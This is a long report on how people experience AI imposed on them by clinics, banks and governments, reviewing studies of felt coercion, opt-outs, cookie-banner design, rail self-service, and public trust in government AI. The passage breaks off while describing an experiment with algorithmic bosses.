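There are hardly any figures on how often people use these rights. The GDPR doesn't require organisations to publish how many people ask for human intervention or how many decisions a reviewer changes. The White House wanted regular public reports on who chose the human alternative, how long they waited and how much extra burden they faced. The closest example is England's register of data opt-outs, which records refusals of data sharing rather than of automated decisions.

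The court cases suggest using these rights takes unusual persistence. The Austrian customer's dispute over a €10-a-month phone contract reached the EU's highest court, and few people would take such a dispute that far. Most people also can't contest a decision unless they know software made it, and New York City's experience suggests many never find out.

If organisations published figures, the share of challenged decisions that reviewers overturned would be more informative than the number of challenges. Say a bank's software rejects 10,000 applicants, 100 of them ask for a review, and the reviewers reverse 30 rejections. People with strong cases are more likely to ask, so this would not prove that 3,000 of the original rejections were wrong. To estimate how many were, the bank would have to send a random sample of the unchallenged rejections to the same reviewers without telling them what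 the software had decided.

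## When people feel coerced

A bank customer with a legal right to contest an automated decision can still feel that they had no choice about it, while a customer without that right may not mind. Researchers have studied this gap between formal rights and felt coercion among psychiatric patients for over 30 years. Hospitals record which patients were legally compelled to stay and which agreed to come, so researchers can compare a patient's legal status with how the admission felt.

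### Being coerced and feeling coerced

About a quarter of legally detained psychiatric patients do not feel coerced, and about a quarter of voluntary patients do, according to a 2012 review cited in *Exploring Patients' Feeling of Being Coerced During Psychiatric Hospital Admission* (Silva, Bachelard and colleagues, 2023). *Factors Associated with Perceived Coercion in Adults Receiving Psychiatric Care* (Lessard-Deschênes, Pariseau-Legault and colleagues, 2025), a later review of 143 sources, gives similar figures.

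Some of the voluntary patients who felt coerced may have been right. Silva and colleagues interviewed 12 patients in Switzerland, including Alice, who was officially admitted voluntarily. She recalled a junior doctor saying it would be nicer for everyone not to have to detain her, but that the doctor would do it if she refused. Researchers use the term "coercive shadow" for cases where people agree because they expect to be forced if they don't. The quarter of voluntary patients who felt coerced therefore probably includes some who had more freedom than they thought, as well as some who had less than their official status implied.

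The philosopher Alan Wertheimer proposed a way to tell coercion from an ordinary incentive. A proposal is a threat if refusing it leaves the person worse off than a "moral baseline", roughly what they are entitled to. Otherwise it is an offer. Suppose two clinics normally see patients within two weeks. The first starts giving patients who accept an AI note-taker an appointment within a week and still sees everyone else within two, which is an offer. The second still sees patients who accept within two weeks but makes everyone else wait four, which is a threat, even though both clinics can advertise a quicker appointment with AI.

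People can disagree about the baseline, meaning what the person was already owed. When a specialist's practice cancelled the appointment of Kobi Leins's child because Leins refused an AI scribe, the practice could have argued that it never owed the family an appointment. A benefits office could not argue this with someone who has a legal claim to the money.

What people believe about their position also affects whether they feel coerced. In a Swiss study that Silva and colleagues cite, 30.4 percent of involuntary patients and 6.6 percent of voluntary ones were wrong about the legal status of their admission. Felt coercion was more closely related to the status patients believed they had than to their actual status. The TSA lets air travellers decline a face scan, but those who don't know this may feel compelled for the same reason.

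Staff can make people feel more or less coerced. Lessard-Deschênes and colleagues found that felt coercion was most consistently linked to relationships with staff and legal status, while its links to patients' personal characteristics and diagnoses were inconsistent. If this carries over to AI, people could feel coerced when a receptionist sighs at their refusal, even if the opt-out policy is carefully written.

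### Three ways to measure it

The standard questionnaire is the MacArthur Perceived Coercion Scale, which has five true-or-false statements about a hospital admission. Each "false" scores one point, so scores run from 0 to 5. Other researchers have adapted the statements. *Perceived Coercion Among Jail Diversion Participants in a Multisite Study* describes a version for people entering a programme that diverts them from jail. The statements could be reworded for AI too.

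| Original statement | Possible wording for an AI note-taker |
|---|---|
| "I felt free to do what I wanted about coming to the hospital" | I felt free to do what I wanted about the AI note-taker |
| "I chose to come into the hospital" | I chose to have the AI note-taker |
| "It was my idea to come to the hospital" | It was my idea to use the AI note-taker |
| "I had a lot of control over whether I went into the hospital" | I had a lot of control over whether the clinic used it |
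| "I had more influence than anyone else on whether I came into the hospital" | I had more influence than anyone else on whether the clinic used it |

XY, the invented patient who gave in to Dr M, would probably score 4 or 5. But a patient who happily agreed would also score at least 1, because the suggestion to use the tool nearly always comes from the clinic. Researchers would have to test the new wording before relying on it. The patient surveys at Kaiser, NYU Langone and Stanford asked about other things, such as comfort and consent.

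In *Perceived Coercion at Hospital Admission and Adherence to Mental Health Treatment*, Rain, Williams and colleagues used the original scale with 825 psychiatric patients in three US cities. Scores clustered at the two ends, and 40.6 percent of patients scored 3 or more. These patients were no less likely than the others to say later that they were taking their medication and attending treatment. An organisation may therefore see nothing unusual in people's later behaviour even if many of them felt coerced. Felt coercion may still do harm. *Coerced Hospital Admission and Symptom Change* found that voluntary patients who felt coerced tended to have poorer outcomes than other groups, though they differed little from detained patients who felt coerced.

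Reactance is the urge to resist a threat to one's freedom, and it is stronger when the freedom matters more to the person. Psychologists measure it by asking about a particular message or request. In questionnaires, people use a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree) to rate statements about the perceived threat and the anger it causes, such as "The message threatened my freedom to choose", "The message tried to pressure me" and "The message made me feel irritated".

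These ratings can depend heavily on tone. In *Polite But Boring?* (2026), 158 US adults imagined making everyday decisions and talked to a chatbot that tried to change their minds. Some were told bluntly what to do, such as not to buy a bigger television, and others got the same kind of advice phrased as a suggestion. Participants rated the polite version as less threatening on average (2.00 against 2.75) and more persuasive (3.44 against 2.62). A clinic that softened the wording of its request could therefore make patients feel less pressure, and perhaps get more of them to agree, without making it any easier to refuse.

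Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, used the threat items to compare reactions to AI and human campaigners. They asked 1,800 people in the US and 1,800 in the UK to imagine that a political campaign wanted to talk to them about an issue they cared about. Replacing a human campaigner with an AI chatbot raised the average threat rating by 0.19 points in the US and 0.27 in the UK, while an openly persuasive purpose raised it by about 0.8 points in both countries. Using AI therefore increased the perceived threat to freedom, but much less than open persuasion did. It also made people think worse of the organisation behind the campaign, but had no detectable effect on their willingness to take part. Nobody in the experiment needed anything from the campaign, so the results are only a rough guide to how people react to AI in a hospital or benefits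 office.

A third group of questions measures perceived control. In research on website privacy, participants rate how much control a consent form gave them over, for example, "who can get access to your personal information". Perceived control can differ from felt coercion. A patient may freely agree to a recording and still feel no control over where it goes afterwards. Some patients who accept a scribe but censor themselves may feel this way.

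### Train tickets without a ticket office

In *Consequences of forcing consumers to use technology-based self-service*, Reinders, Dabholkar and Frambach (2008) tested what happens when a company removes the human option. They worked with the Dutch railways, which had already closed the ticket offices at smaller stations. Their later Dutch report of the study, *De invloed van gedwongen gebruik van technology-based self-service* (2011), gives detailed results.

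The researchers approached 4,000 rail customers and got 1,150 usable responses. Each customer read a scenario about either buying a ticket or getting travel information. The researchers randomly assigned some customers to use only a machine or only the internet, others to choose between two options, such as a machine and a staffed counter, and others to choose among all three. About half of those with no choice learned that they could fall back on an employee. Customers then rated the self-service and the railway on scales from 1 to 7.

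| Average rating | No choice, no fallback | No choice, staff fallback | Two options | All three options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-service, buying a ticket | 2.48 | 2.89 | 3.55 | 3.78 |
| Railway, buying a ticket | 2.66 | 3.73 | 4.36 | 5.04 |
| Self-service, travel information | 2.59 | 3.01 | 3.58 | 3.65 |
| Railway, travel information | 3.15 | 4.02 | 4.79 | 5.09 |

Forced use damaged opinions of the railway as well as of the machine. Ticket buyers with no choice were also more inclined to switch to another form of transport (3.99 out of 7, compared with 2.52 for those with all three options). The fallback closed a little under half of the gap between no choice and full choice in opinions of the railway, and about a third to two-fifths of the gap in opinions of the self-service. Customers with a fallback still felt they had little choice. Ticket buyers with one rated the amount of choice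 at 2.88, compared with 2.17 for those without it and 5.76 for those with all three options.

Two options were much better than one, but a third added little, except that it improved ticket buyers' opinion of the railway. A choice between two kinds of self-service worked about as well as a choice that included the counter. A bank might therefore make customers feel freer and less resentful by letting them choose between a chatbot and a voice bot, without employing anyone to answer the phone. But this would not help customers who need to talk to a person.

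Experience with self-service made customers like the machines slightly more, but it did not significantly improve their opinion of the railway. People may get used to a tool without forgiving the organisation that imposed it. This could matter for AI because organisations often expect complaints to fade once the technology becomes familiar.

The study predates modern AI, and customers only imagined the situation. A ticket machine also does a simple, fixed task, and customers can check at once whether the ticket is right. AI in an essential service may interpret what a patient said or judge whether a claimant is honest, and its mistakes may be harder for people to spot and correct.

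### People who ask for a person and get an AI

In two experiments from *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), people recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI chatbot or a human stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other, regardless of their choice, for a five-minute text conversation. They analysed data from 944 people who had shared an experience. Between 63 and 70 percent of participants had chosen the AI.

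People who chose the AI and got it rated the conversation as more empathetic and enjoyable than people who talked to a human did. That advantage disappeared among people who got the AI after asking for a human. The researchers used a language model to rate the AI's replies for empathy and found no difference between the two groups that got the AI, so the same service seems to have felt worse to people who hadn't wanted it.

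Even so, 70.1 percent of everyone assigned to the AI said they would choose AI in future, compared with 45.5 percent of those assigned to a human. Being assigned to the AI also increased this preference among people who had originally asked for a human. Five minutes with the AI raised their opinion of its emotional support to the level that people who chose AI had started with. In a separate 28-day study of 981 people, run with OpenAI, daily conversations also moved preferences towards AI, but only when the conversations became personal.

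Emotional support from a study partner is not an essential service. The human partners were untrained fellow participants, so they were weaker competition than a nurse or an experienced bank employee would be. Participants had signed up for a study, and Shi and colleagues measured their preferences and conversation quality, not whether they felt coerced.

### Cookie banners and perceived control

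Website cookie banners, which ask visitors to accept tracking, have much the same parts as an opt-out for AI. Graßl, Schraffenberger and colleagues ran two experiments on these banners with people in Britain (*Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests*, 2021). Participants thought they were judging the design of eight news websites, each of which opened with a cookie banner. The researchers varied whether one answer was preselected, whether its button was coloured, and whether the other answer was hidden behind a button labelled "Manage options".

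The first experiment, with 228 people, tested three banner designs that favoured tracking. Participants agreed to tracking in 93.8 percent of cases, and none of the designs made a clear difference. People almost always agreed even when the banner was neutral, which left little room for the designs to increase agreement. Graßl and colleagues suggest that years of cookie banners have trained people to accept.

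In the second experiment, with 255 people, the researchers reversed the designs to favour refusing. Agreement fell to 53.2 percent. Preselecting "Do Not Agree" doubled the odds that people refused, and hiding "Agree" behind the extra step multiplied them by about two and a half. Button colour made no clear difference.

Afterwards, participants looked at screenshots of the banners and rated how much control each had given them over their data, from 0 to 100. The ratings averaged only 32 in the first experiment and 40 in the second, although everyone could refuse on every site. Preselecting an answer did not noticeably change the ratings. Hiding an answer behind "Manage options" slightly raised them in both experiments, though in the second the effect was barely distinguishable from zero. Graßl and colleagues suspect that the words "Manage options" made people feel in charge, but did not test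 another label.

The control ratings have weaknesses. The slider started at "Not at all", which may have pulled answers down, and participants gave their ratings only after visiting all eight sites. In the second experiment, they misremembered their choice in 15.3 percent of cases, compared with 2.6 percent in the first. The clicks are stronger evidence than the ratings because participants made them while they thought the banners were a side issue.

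### What a satisfaction survey can miss

High satisfaction scores don't prove that an opt-out works, because people can be satisfied with a service they would have refused. In the Shi experiments, people who asked for a human and got the AI were more satisfied than those who got the human they asked for, although the difference was clear only when the researchers combined both experiments.

People who end up liking the result can also still feel that they were forced. Gardner and colleagues (1999), in *Patients’ Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization*, found that 52 percent of psychiatric patients who had thought they didn't need to be in hospital later said they had needed it, but their sense of coercion did not fade. Someone might similarly decide that an AI scribe produced a better note and still resent how the clinic got them to accept it.

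Satisfaction scores can also barely change when an opt-out improves. In a hypothetical clinic with 1,000 patients, 200 want a visit without AI but can't work out how to refuse it. If 150 of those 200 and 700 of the other 800 are satisfied with their visit, the score is 85 percent. The clinic then fixes the opt-out, and all 200 get the visit they want. If 170 of them are satisfied and satisfaction among the other 800 stays the same, the score rises to only 87 percent, even though 200 people now have a choice.

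Some people with the strongest objections never receive a survey. Leins's child had no appointment to rate, and a bank customer who gave up on the chatbot may not get the questionnaire sent after a completed call.

Asking people how much control they felt would not solve the problem. In the second cookie experiment, the "Manage options" button steered people without making them feel less in control. Low scores can also mislead. Participants in the first experiment reported little control even over the banners that made refusing easiest, so a clinic with a good opt-out could get a poor score from people who distrust all consent forms.

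A better check is to ask a sample of patients whether they would rather have refused, as the two invented hospitals could. A clinic could also have volunteers try to refuse and record how long it took and what staff said. The perceived-coercion questions would then add how the experience felt to patients, which neither check can measure.

### General unease about AI

Most Americans say they have little or no control over whether AI enters their lives, according to Pew Research Center's *AI in Americans' lives*. Pew's question covers search engines, social media, work and hospitals together, so a respondent could be thinking of a doctor's office or of an unwanted summary above their search results. When Consumer Reports asked about AI in major financial decisions, it found that people want a say.

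For *Americans Feel AI’s Impact and Worry About the Future* (2026), the polling firm Change Research surveyed 1,741 US voters between 5 and 18 February 2026 and asked them to describe in their own words how they use AI. A recurring complaint among those who avoid it was that companies force it on them. "It's forced upon me. I have no option to not use it", wrote one man under 35, giving Google's AI search results as an example. A woman had switched her search engine and personal email to get away from AI she couldn't turn off.

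These answers are revealing because the question didn't mention coercion. But Change Research doesn't report how many people complained of it, and most of the complaints were about search engines and built-in features. The survey is therefore good evidence that some Americans resent AI in consumer products, but weak evidence that people feel coerced in essential services.

General worry about AI can also affect how people describe a particular encounter. In the US half of the Jungherr and Rauchfleisch experiment, the riskier people considered AI in general, the more threatening they found the chatbot compared with a human campaigner. The UK half showed no clear pattern. A patient who is anxious about AI taking jobs might report feeling pressured by an AI scribe that the clinic made easy to refuse, while a patient who is enthusiastic about AI might not notice real pressure.

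To tell the two apart, researchers would need to ask about a specific event, such as a clinician asking to turn on the scribe, and measure general attitudes to AI separately. They would also need a comparison group, because hospital visits and benefit claims can make people feel powerless without any AI, as can the sense that government is out of their control. If 20 percent of patients at a clinic with a scribe felt they had no real choice about how the visit went, the clinic could attribute this to the scribe only if fewer patients felt that way at similar visits without one.

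## How AI in government changes trust and the sense of control

In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) asked people in the UK to read about an imaginary public service run by officials or by AI, and then to rate their government. People who read about AI that worked well trusted the government more, but also felt they had less control over it. When the description added a serious drawback, trust fell below the level among people who read about a service run by officials.

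### Five versions of the same service

The experiment is based on principal-agent theory, which political scientists and economists use to study delegation. A principal, such as a minister, hands a task to an agent, such as a civil servant, who knows more about the work than the principal can easily check. Wuttke and colleagues treat AI as a new kind of agent and the public as the ultimate principal. AI has no selfish motives, but biased data or badly defined goals can still produce results the principal did not want. People may then be unable to understand its decisions (a problem of assessability), challenge them (contestability), or go back to human officials once those officials have lost the expertise (dependency).

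The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, an online panel, to resemble the UK population in sex, age and political affiliation, and analysed answers from 1,198 of them. Each person read descriptions of tax returns, welfare applications and bail decisions, in random order. A computer randomly picked which of five versions of each description they saw.

In the human version of the welfare description, officials check every document by hand. A standard application often takes four to six weeks, and officials sometimes make mistakes or apply the rules inconsistently. In the benefits version, AI processes every application, often approves simple ones within 24 hours, and applies the rules in the same way to everyone. The other three versions repeat the benefits text and add a paragraph about one drawback:

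- Dependency: the agency has laid off so many officials that those who remain can hardly correct the AI's errors.
- Contestability: AI also handles the first appeal, and few claimants have the time or expertise to get further.
- Assessability: nobody knows how the AI decides, including the agency itself, and critics suspect that it disadvantages groups such as single parents and minorities.

After each description, participants rated four statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Two measured trust that the government would act in citizens' best interests and make "quick and good decisions". The other two measured loss of control, with the wording "we are losing control over the important decisions of government" and a statement that "anonymous forces beyond my control" make decisions affecting the participant's life. Participants also said whether the state should use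 more AI, less AI or about the same amount.

| Version | Trust in government | Sense of lost control |
|---|---|---|
| Officials | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI with benefits | 3.71 | 4.50 |
| AI with benefits, plus dependency | 2.70 | 5.43 |
| AI with benefits, plus lack of contestability | 2.76 | 5.36 |
| AI with benefits, plus opacity | 2.66 | 5.43 |

Reading about the benefits raised trust by half a point, but adding any of the drawbacks lowered it by about a full point. Participants' sense of lost control rose even when they read only about benefits. This sense is broader than felt coercion, since someone can feel that the government is out of control without having been pushed into anything.

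After reading about a drawback, between 65.6 and 70.5 percent of participants wanted the state to use less AI. The service they read about used AI to process every case, so some may have wanted to reduce the use of AI rather than end it.

The results for welfare differed from the averages across services. The benefits version raised trust most in welfare, from 2.97 to 3.64. The dependency and contestability versions lowered trust by only 0.24 and 0.20 points compared with the human version, differences that could be due to chance. Only the opacity version clearly lowered it. Wuttke and colleagues say that even beneficial AI increased the sense of lost control in all three services, but the increase in welfare was 0.23 points and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Perhaps participants tolerated a flawed AI more in welfare because the human service sounded so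 bad, with delays that caused hardship and stretched to months in a downturn.

### Failure by success

Wuttke and colleagues fear a pattern they call "failure by success". A government gives AI some routine work, refunds arrive sooner, and people trust the government more. This encourages the government to extend AI to more decisions and let experienced officials go. People then discover that they can't understand the AI's decisions or get them corrected. Trust falls below where it started, but the government no longer has the staff it would need to go back.

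In the experiment, people reacted well to a description of efficient AI and badly to a description of AI that had escaped control, which supports the first and last steps of this account. The middle step, in which wider use makes the public aware of the drawbacks, is a prediction. Participants typically finished the survey in six and a half minutes, so the researchers could not observe opinions changing with experience. They used the versions that described drawbacks to approximate a future public that knows more about government AI.

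That approximation is open to doubt because the descriptions present the drawbacks as facts. Participants in the opacity group read that nobody could trace the AI's decisions and that its developer refused to disclose how it was trained, which goes well beyond saying that AI can be hard to explain. The tax version of the contestability description ends by calling the tax office a "dehumanised bureaucratic apparatus". Few people would trust a government more after reading that, whether AI or humans made the decisions. People who learned more about a well-run system might react quite differently.

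Still, the failures described are realistic. In the Netherlands, a government system wrongly accused 26,000 families of fraud and disproportionately targeted people with dual nationality or a migrant background. Amsterdam suspended a later pilot called Smart Check, which scored welfare applications for signs of fraud, after criticism that it flagged immigrants, women and parents too often. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) adds that applicants often got no clear reason for the suspicion and no effective way to contest it. Wuttke and colleagues' results are probably a fair guide to how people would react to news of such a case.

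The human version isn't a neutral baseline either. It emphasizes delays and mistakes, so part of the half-point rise in trust may come from comparing efficient AI with a slow, error-prone office. Compared with a quick and competent human service, AI might not have raised trust at all, and the drawback versions would then have looked even worse.

It is also unclear which government participants were rating. Each description asked them to imagine that their country's service worked in a certain way, and the trust questions then referred to "this country", so some may have rated the imagined government and others the real one. Either way, a lower score a minute after reading a bleak story doesn't show that trust would stay low.

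The experiment's main gap for default-on AI is that participants aren't told whether a person can refuse it. In all the AI versions, AI handles or assesses every case first, which amounts to a mandate, so the experiment can't separate unease about AI from unease about being unable to avoid it. An opt-out might reduce the feeling that anonymous forces make decisions about one's life, since a claimant could at least choose an official. It would probably do less to reduce the feeling that "we" are losing control of government, because AI would still handle most other people's cases. Wuttke and colleagues combined the two statements into one score, which would blur this difference.

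The study's pre-test, with 301 other participants, suggests that a human alternative could matter. People who read the dependency version agreed 1.57 points more strongly than those who read the human version that the government could no longer function effectively without AI. The benefits version also raised agreement, by 0.81 points, although it never mentioned layoffs or dependence. Participants seem to have assumed that officials would no longer be there once AI took over the work. Telling them that officials were still available might have corrected that assumption and perhaps eased some of the sense of lost control.

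Wuttke and colleagues could test the effect of an opt-out by adding one sentence to half of the AI descriptions, saying that anyone may choose to have an official decide instead, with the usual wait of four to six weeks. They would also need a version in which the official is as quick as the AI, because a long wait is itself a burden on people who opt out.

### What people expect of government AI

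Surveys outside the experiment show the same split between practical benefits and control. In 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, asked people how confident they were that government agencies using AI in the future would achieve six outcomes. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) reports the results.

| Expected outcome | Share confident, OECD average |
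|---|---|
| Services better tailored to individual needs | 43% |
| Lower costs | 42% |
| Human oversight and final say in critical areas | 37% |
| Fair and unbiased treatment | 35% |
| Openness about how and where AI is used | 34% |
| Protection of personal information | 32% |

On average, 35 percent of people were confident in none of the six, and the OECD calls this group "very skeptical". That label is too strong for some of them, because the OECD counted people as confident only if they answered 6 or more on a scale from 0 to 10. Someone who answered 5 to every question would also be "very skeptical". Neutral and "don't know" answers together made up as much as a quarter of responses. Much of the apparent scepticism may therefore come from people who are undecided, and whose first experience of government AI could raise or lower their confidence.

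People who trusted their government were more optimistic about its use of AI, but countries with high trust were not consistently more optimistic than others. More than 40 percent of people in Norway, Iceland and the UK expressed low confidence. So did more than 40 percent in Estonia, although it is one of the most digital states. A government therefore can't assume that its general reputation will carry over to its AI, or that people used to online services will welcome it.

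The OECD found more optimism among people who said they knew more about AI. About three in ten of those who felt able to explain AI to others were very positive, compared with about one in ten of those unfamiliar with the term. This is weak evidence against the prediction that awareness will erode support, because people rated their own knowledge and enthusiasts are more likely to read about AI. Knowing what AI is also differs from knowing that a benefits office can no longer correct its software. The OECD expects that wider use could either improve opinions or make people more conscious of the risks.

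Confidence was lower among people who depend more on public services or have more reason to fear unfair treatment. Forty percent of people who felt they might face discrimination, and 37 percent of those who felt financially insecure, were confident in none of the outcomes. Age made a larger difference, with 41 percent of people aged 50 or over confident in none, compared with 24 percent of those under 30. Older people trusted the national government at least as much as younger people did, so their doubts seem to be about AI in particular.

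The OECD advises governments to keep non-digital and human-supported channels for people who prefer them. This may be good advice, but the OECD's survey did not test it. None of the six outcomes in the survey concerns being able to choose a person. Human oversight does not provide that choice, because an official can supervise a system that a claimant cannot avoid. Confidence in the six outcomes was most strongly linked to expecting the government to regulate new technology well. People who expected this were confident in 0.75 more of the outcomes than similar people who did not. Like the other links in the survey, this is a correlation, and a generally hopeful person might give high ratings to everything.

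### When people spend hours on one tool

UK polls also show little enthusiasm for government AI. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, commissioned a 2025 survey of 2,050 adults in which 40 percent trusted the public sector to use AI responsibly. Forty-one percent agreed that AI is dangerous and should not be used in the public sector, while 29 percent wanted it widely adopted there. In *Giving the public a seat at the table on AI decision*, Kathy Peach, who directs the Nesta centre behind the survey, describes the same 41 percent as viewing AI as "dangerous or unproven". The difference in wording matters because a person who thinks a tool is unproven may only want more testing. In a 2026 Ipsos poll, more people saw risks than benefits in public-sector AI, and many feared a loss of human contact, according to Computing's *Britons fear AI could erode 'human touch' in public services, poll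 suggests*.

Nesta also consulted a group closer to the informed public that Wuttke and colleagues imagine. In 18 workshops of about three and a half hours each, 137 people assessed Magic Notes, which records and summarises social workers' meetings much as an AI scribe does for doctors. Afterwards, 74 percent thought the benefits outweighed the risks. Participants also had criticisms, and Nesta advised councils to develop protocols for consent and to monitor how service users experience the tool.

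Workshop participants mostly favoured Magic Notes after learning more about it, in contrast to the results for the drawback versions in the experiment. But the two studies covered different kinds of AI. Magic Notes drafts records for a social worker to review, whereas the imagined welfare system in the experiment decides who gets money. Only 13 percent of workshop participants were satisfied with the current social care process, so almost any improvement may have appealed to them. Nesta does not report what share favoured the tool before the discussion, and it has an interest in showing that its consultation method builds trust.

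An earlier Nesta exercise did measure opinions before and after participants discussed a government tool that analyses responses to public consultations. Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Social Readiness* lists a 12 percent increase in comfort with AI in public services and an 11 percent increase in trust that the public sector would use it responsibly. The developers accepted all the participants' recommendations. Being consulted may have raised trust as much as learning about the tool did, and neither exercise had a comparison group to separate the two effects. A hospital or benefits office that only sends people a leaflet about its AI shouldn't expect the same gains.

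### Estonia's virtual assistant

Estonians already deal with their government online, and the state is developing Bürokratt, a network of chatbots meant to answer questions and carry out services. For *When citizens meet the chatbot*, Alishani and Homburg (2025) surveyed 1,058 residents in summer 2024 about two imagined conversations with a chatbot, one about renewing a passport and the other about getting medical help and booking an appointment. The descriptions called the chatbot a "virtual assistant" so that people would not simply react to the term AI.

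The researchers randomly varied whether the chatbot asked for a little information or more, and whether it explained its answer in plain language. Neither significantly affected how willing people were to use it. Average willingness was lukewarm, at about 3.7 out of 7 in both cases.

People's attitudes predicted their willingness to use the chatbots. For the passport chatbot, the strongest predictor was whether people thought it useful. For the medical one, it was trust in the technology, and people with more privacy concerns were slightly less willing. Trust in government made no significant difference for either chatbot. Alishani and Homburg measured these attitudes in the same survey instead of varying them, so they can't show that making a chatbot more useful would make people more willing to use it. People may have called a chatbot useful because they already liked the idea.

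The Estonian study and the UK experiment varied very different things, which may be why opacity cut trust sharply only in the UK. In Estonia, some participants read about a chatbot that left out an explanation during a routine task. In the UK, some read about a system that nobody could explain, which rejected people's applications for money and might be biased. A missing explanation probably matters more when a person has lost something and wants to know why. The studies also measured different outcomes: whether people would use a service in Estonia, and how the service affected their opinion of the government in the UK. A person may use a chatbot because it is convenient and still think less of the agency behind it, as customers of the Dutch railways did when they grew used to ticket machines.

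Alishani and Homburg acknowledge that their participants saw only the chatbot, although Estonians can also use offices, websites and email. They recommend offering chatbots as one option among several. Their experiment can't show how much the other options would add, and the OECD's advice has the same limitation.

### Experiments that vary the human alternative

No published experiment seems to have randomised whether people can refuse AI in a government service and then measured their trust in the government. Several come close, but each varies something other than an opt-out, measures something other than trust, or concerns a different kind of service.

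| Experiment | What the researchers varied | What they measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, hiring | Option of a human evaluation from the start | Which system job seekers would choose | Opt-out made a system more likely to be chosen |
| Reinders and colleagues, rail tickets | Staff as a fallback for forced self-service | Opinion of the railway | Fallback improved it, but less than a full choice did |
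| Dong and colleagues, welfare | Appeal to a person after a rejection | Preference for AI or an official | No detectable change |
| University of Exeter, visas and parking permits | Human involvement and an appeals system, among other features | Acceptance and perceived fairness | Both features tended to raise acceptance |
| *Balancing Automation and Discretion*, ID renewal and housing | Whether AI or a person decided | Participants' ratings | No significant effects |

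The hiring study is the only one with a true opt-out from AI. Job seekers valued it about as much when a person already made the final decision as when AI decided alone, so the right to choose a human still mattered when one was already involved. They valued the opt-out about the same as a meaningful explanation and nearly twice as much as an independent audit for bias. But Wang and colleagues asked which system people preferred and how acceptable it was, and neither question measures trust in the employer. They also note that job applicants can usually apply elsewhere, and that the findings need testing where people can't. Benefit claimants are an obvious group for such a test.

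The closest experiment in government is in *False Consensus Biases AI Against Vulnerable Stakeholders* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2024). It asked 1,462 people in the UK, about half of them claiming Universal Credit, whether an official or an AI program should decide claims for the benefit. Officials would take four weeks. The AI would be up to three weeks faster but could wrongly reject up to 20 percent more claims. Participants who answered for themselves would accept about five percentage points more wrongful rejections for each week saved. When the AI and officials were equally fast and accurate, these participants still leaned slightly towards officials, averaging 45 on a scale from 0 (definitely an official) to 100 (definitely the AI).

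Some participants also learned that claimants who felt wrongly rejected could appeal to a person. They believed this, but it did not change their preferences. According to the Max Planck Society, the published version of the research, which covers more than 3,200 people, found that trust in AI rose slightly and overall opinion changed little. Even a claimant who wins an appeal may already have missed a rent payment.

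Dong and colleagues found that opposition to the AI was closely correlated with an expected loss of trust in a government that used it. The same people answered both questions at the same time, so the correlation can't show which attitude came first. Claimants were on average 5.7 points less willing than non-claimants to let AI decide. Non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness by 4.2 points, even when offered a small payment for accurate guesses. A ministry that relied on a general poll could therefore misjudge how claimants would react.

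In an experiment described in the University of Exeter's *Human input boosts citizens’ acceptance of AI and perceptions of fairness*, 2,143 people in the UK compared systems for processing visas and parking permits. More human involvement generally made AI more acceptable, and an appeals system improved both acceptance and perceived fairness. For parking permits, though, people preferred to limit officials' discretion. They may have worried that officials could play favourites in cases a simple rule could settle. If so, the value of a human alternative depends on whether a case needs judgement.

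*Balancing Automation and Discretion* (2026) comes closest to testing a real encounter with a government service. Forty-three people used a self-service kiosk to renew an ID and apply for social housing, while a researcher secretly controlled the machine. Depending on the group, AI decided alone, AI decided under human supervision, or a person decided with advice from AI. Ratings did not differ significantly between the groups, but with about 14 people in each, the study could detect only a very large effect. In interviews, participants wanted a person with real influence who would listen to their circumstances before the decision and help with an appeal afterwards.

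An agency that already uses AI on its phone lines or applications could fairly easily run the missing experiment on opt-outs. It would offer 1,000 randomly chosen claimants a choice between the AI and an official, send another 1,000 to the AI as usual, and ask everyone about trust and control a month later. If 100 of the first group chose an official, the agency should still compare all 1,000 with the other 1,000. Those 100 probably distrusted the AI to begin with, so comparing them with everyone else would make the opt-out look harmful. Comparing the full groups would also capture any reassurance the other 900 got from having the choice.

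## Whether imposed AI raises support for AI rules

A benefit claimant who can't choose an official over an AI might come to accept the system, or might want a law that guarantees the choice. As organisations impose AI on more people, demand for rules should grow if imposition provokes people, as the idea of reactance suggests, but fade if they get used to AI.

Some well-known cases support the first expectation. In 2020 Britain's education department dropped an algorithm that had replaced students' exam grades during the pandemic, after widespread criticism. The Dutch government resigned in 2021 over a fraud-detection system that had led to false accusations against thousands of families. Toronto gave up a plan with a sister company of Google for a "smart city" district full of sensors, after three years of argument. But the Toronto protests began before the sensors were in place, so opponents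 were reacting to what they had heard about the system, not to living with it.

Some evidence supports the second expectation too. Dutch rail customers with more experience of ticket machines liked them slightly better, and using a chatbot for five minutes made people more willing to choose one again. But those studies measured opinions of the tools, and people can like a tool and still want rules for it.

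A patient might be glad that her clinic uses an AI scribe, think the law should make clinics ask first, and doubt that the government could enforce such a law. Imposed AI could change a person's support for using AI, support for regulating it, or confidence in the regulator without changing the other two.

### Workers with an algorithm for a boss

Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv ran an experiment in which more than 1,500 workers got either a human boss or an algorithmic one, with no say in which, according to King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026). Margalit and Raviv then asked the workers what they thought of AI in public decisions.

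The researchers recruited Americans in February 2023 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where employers post small paid tasks. The workers first took a survey on social issues for $0.80. Among unrelated questions, the researchers asked whether predictive algorithms should replace people in decisions such as granting parole, allocating food stamps, approving visas and placing police patrols. Most workers opposed this, especially for decisions that punish people.

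The workers then heard about two more tasks, each taking about eight minutes. One was cataloguing short texts for $1, and the other was rating the tone of comments for $3. The employer said this second task suited people who were good at seeing the bigger picture. The pay and the descriptions gave workers good reason to prefer the rating task.

Three days later, workers who clicked on a link learned which task they had got and whether an algorithm or a named member of staff had chosen it for them. Both were in fact assigned at random, and everyone did the same work under different labels, reading eight expert comments and judging how positive or negative each one was. Some workers read comments that mostly praised AI, others read mostly critical ones, and the rest read about fashion trends.

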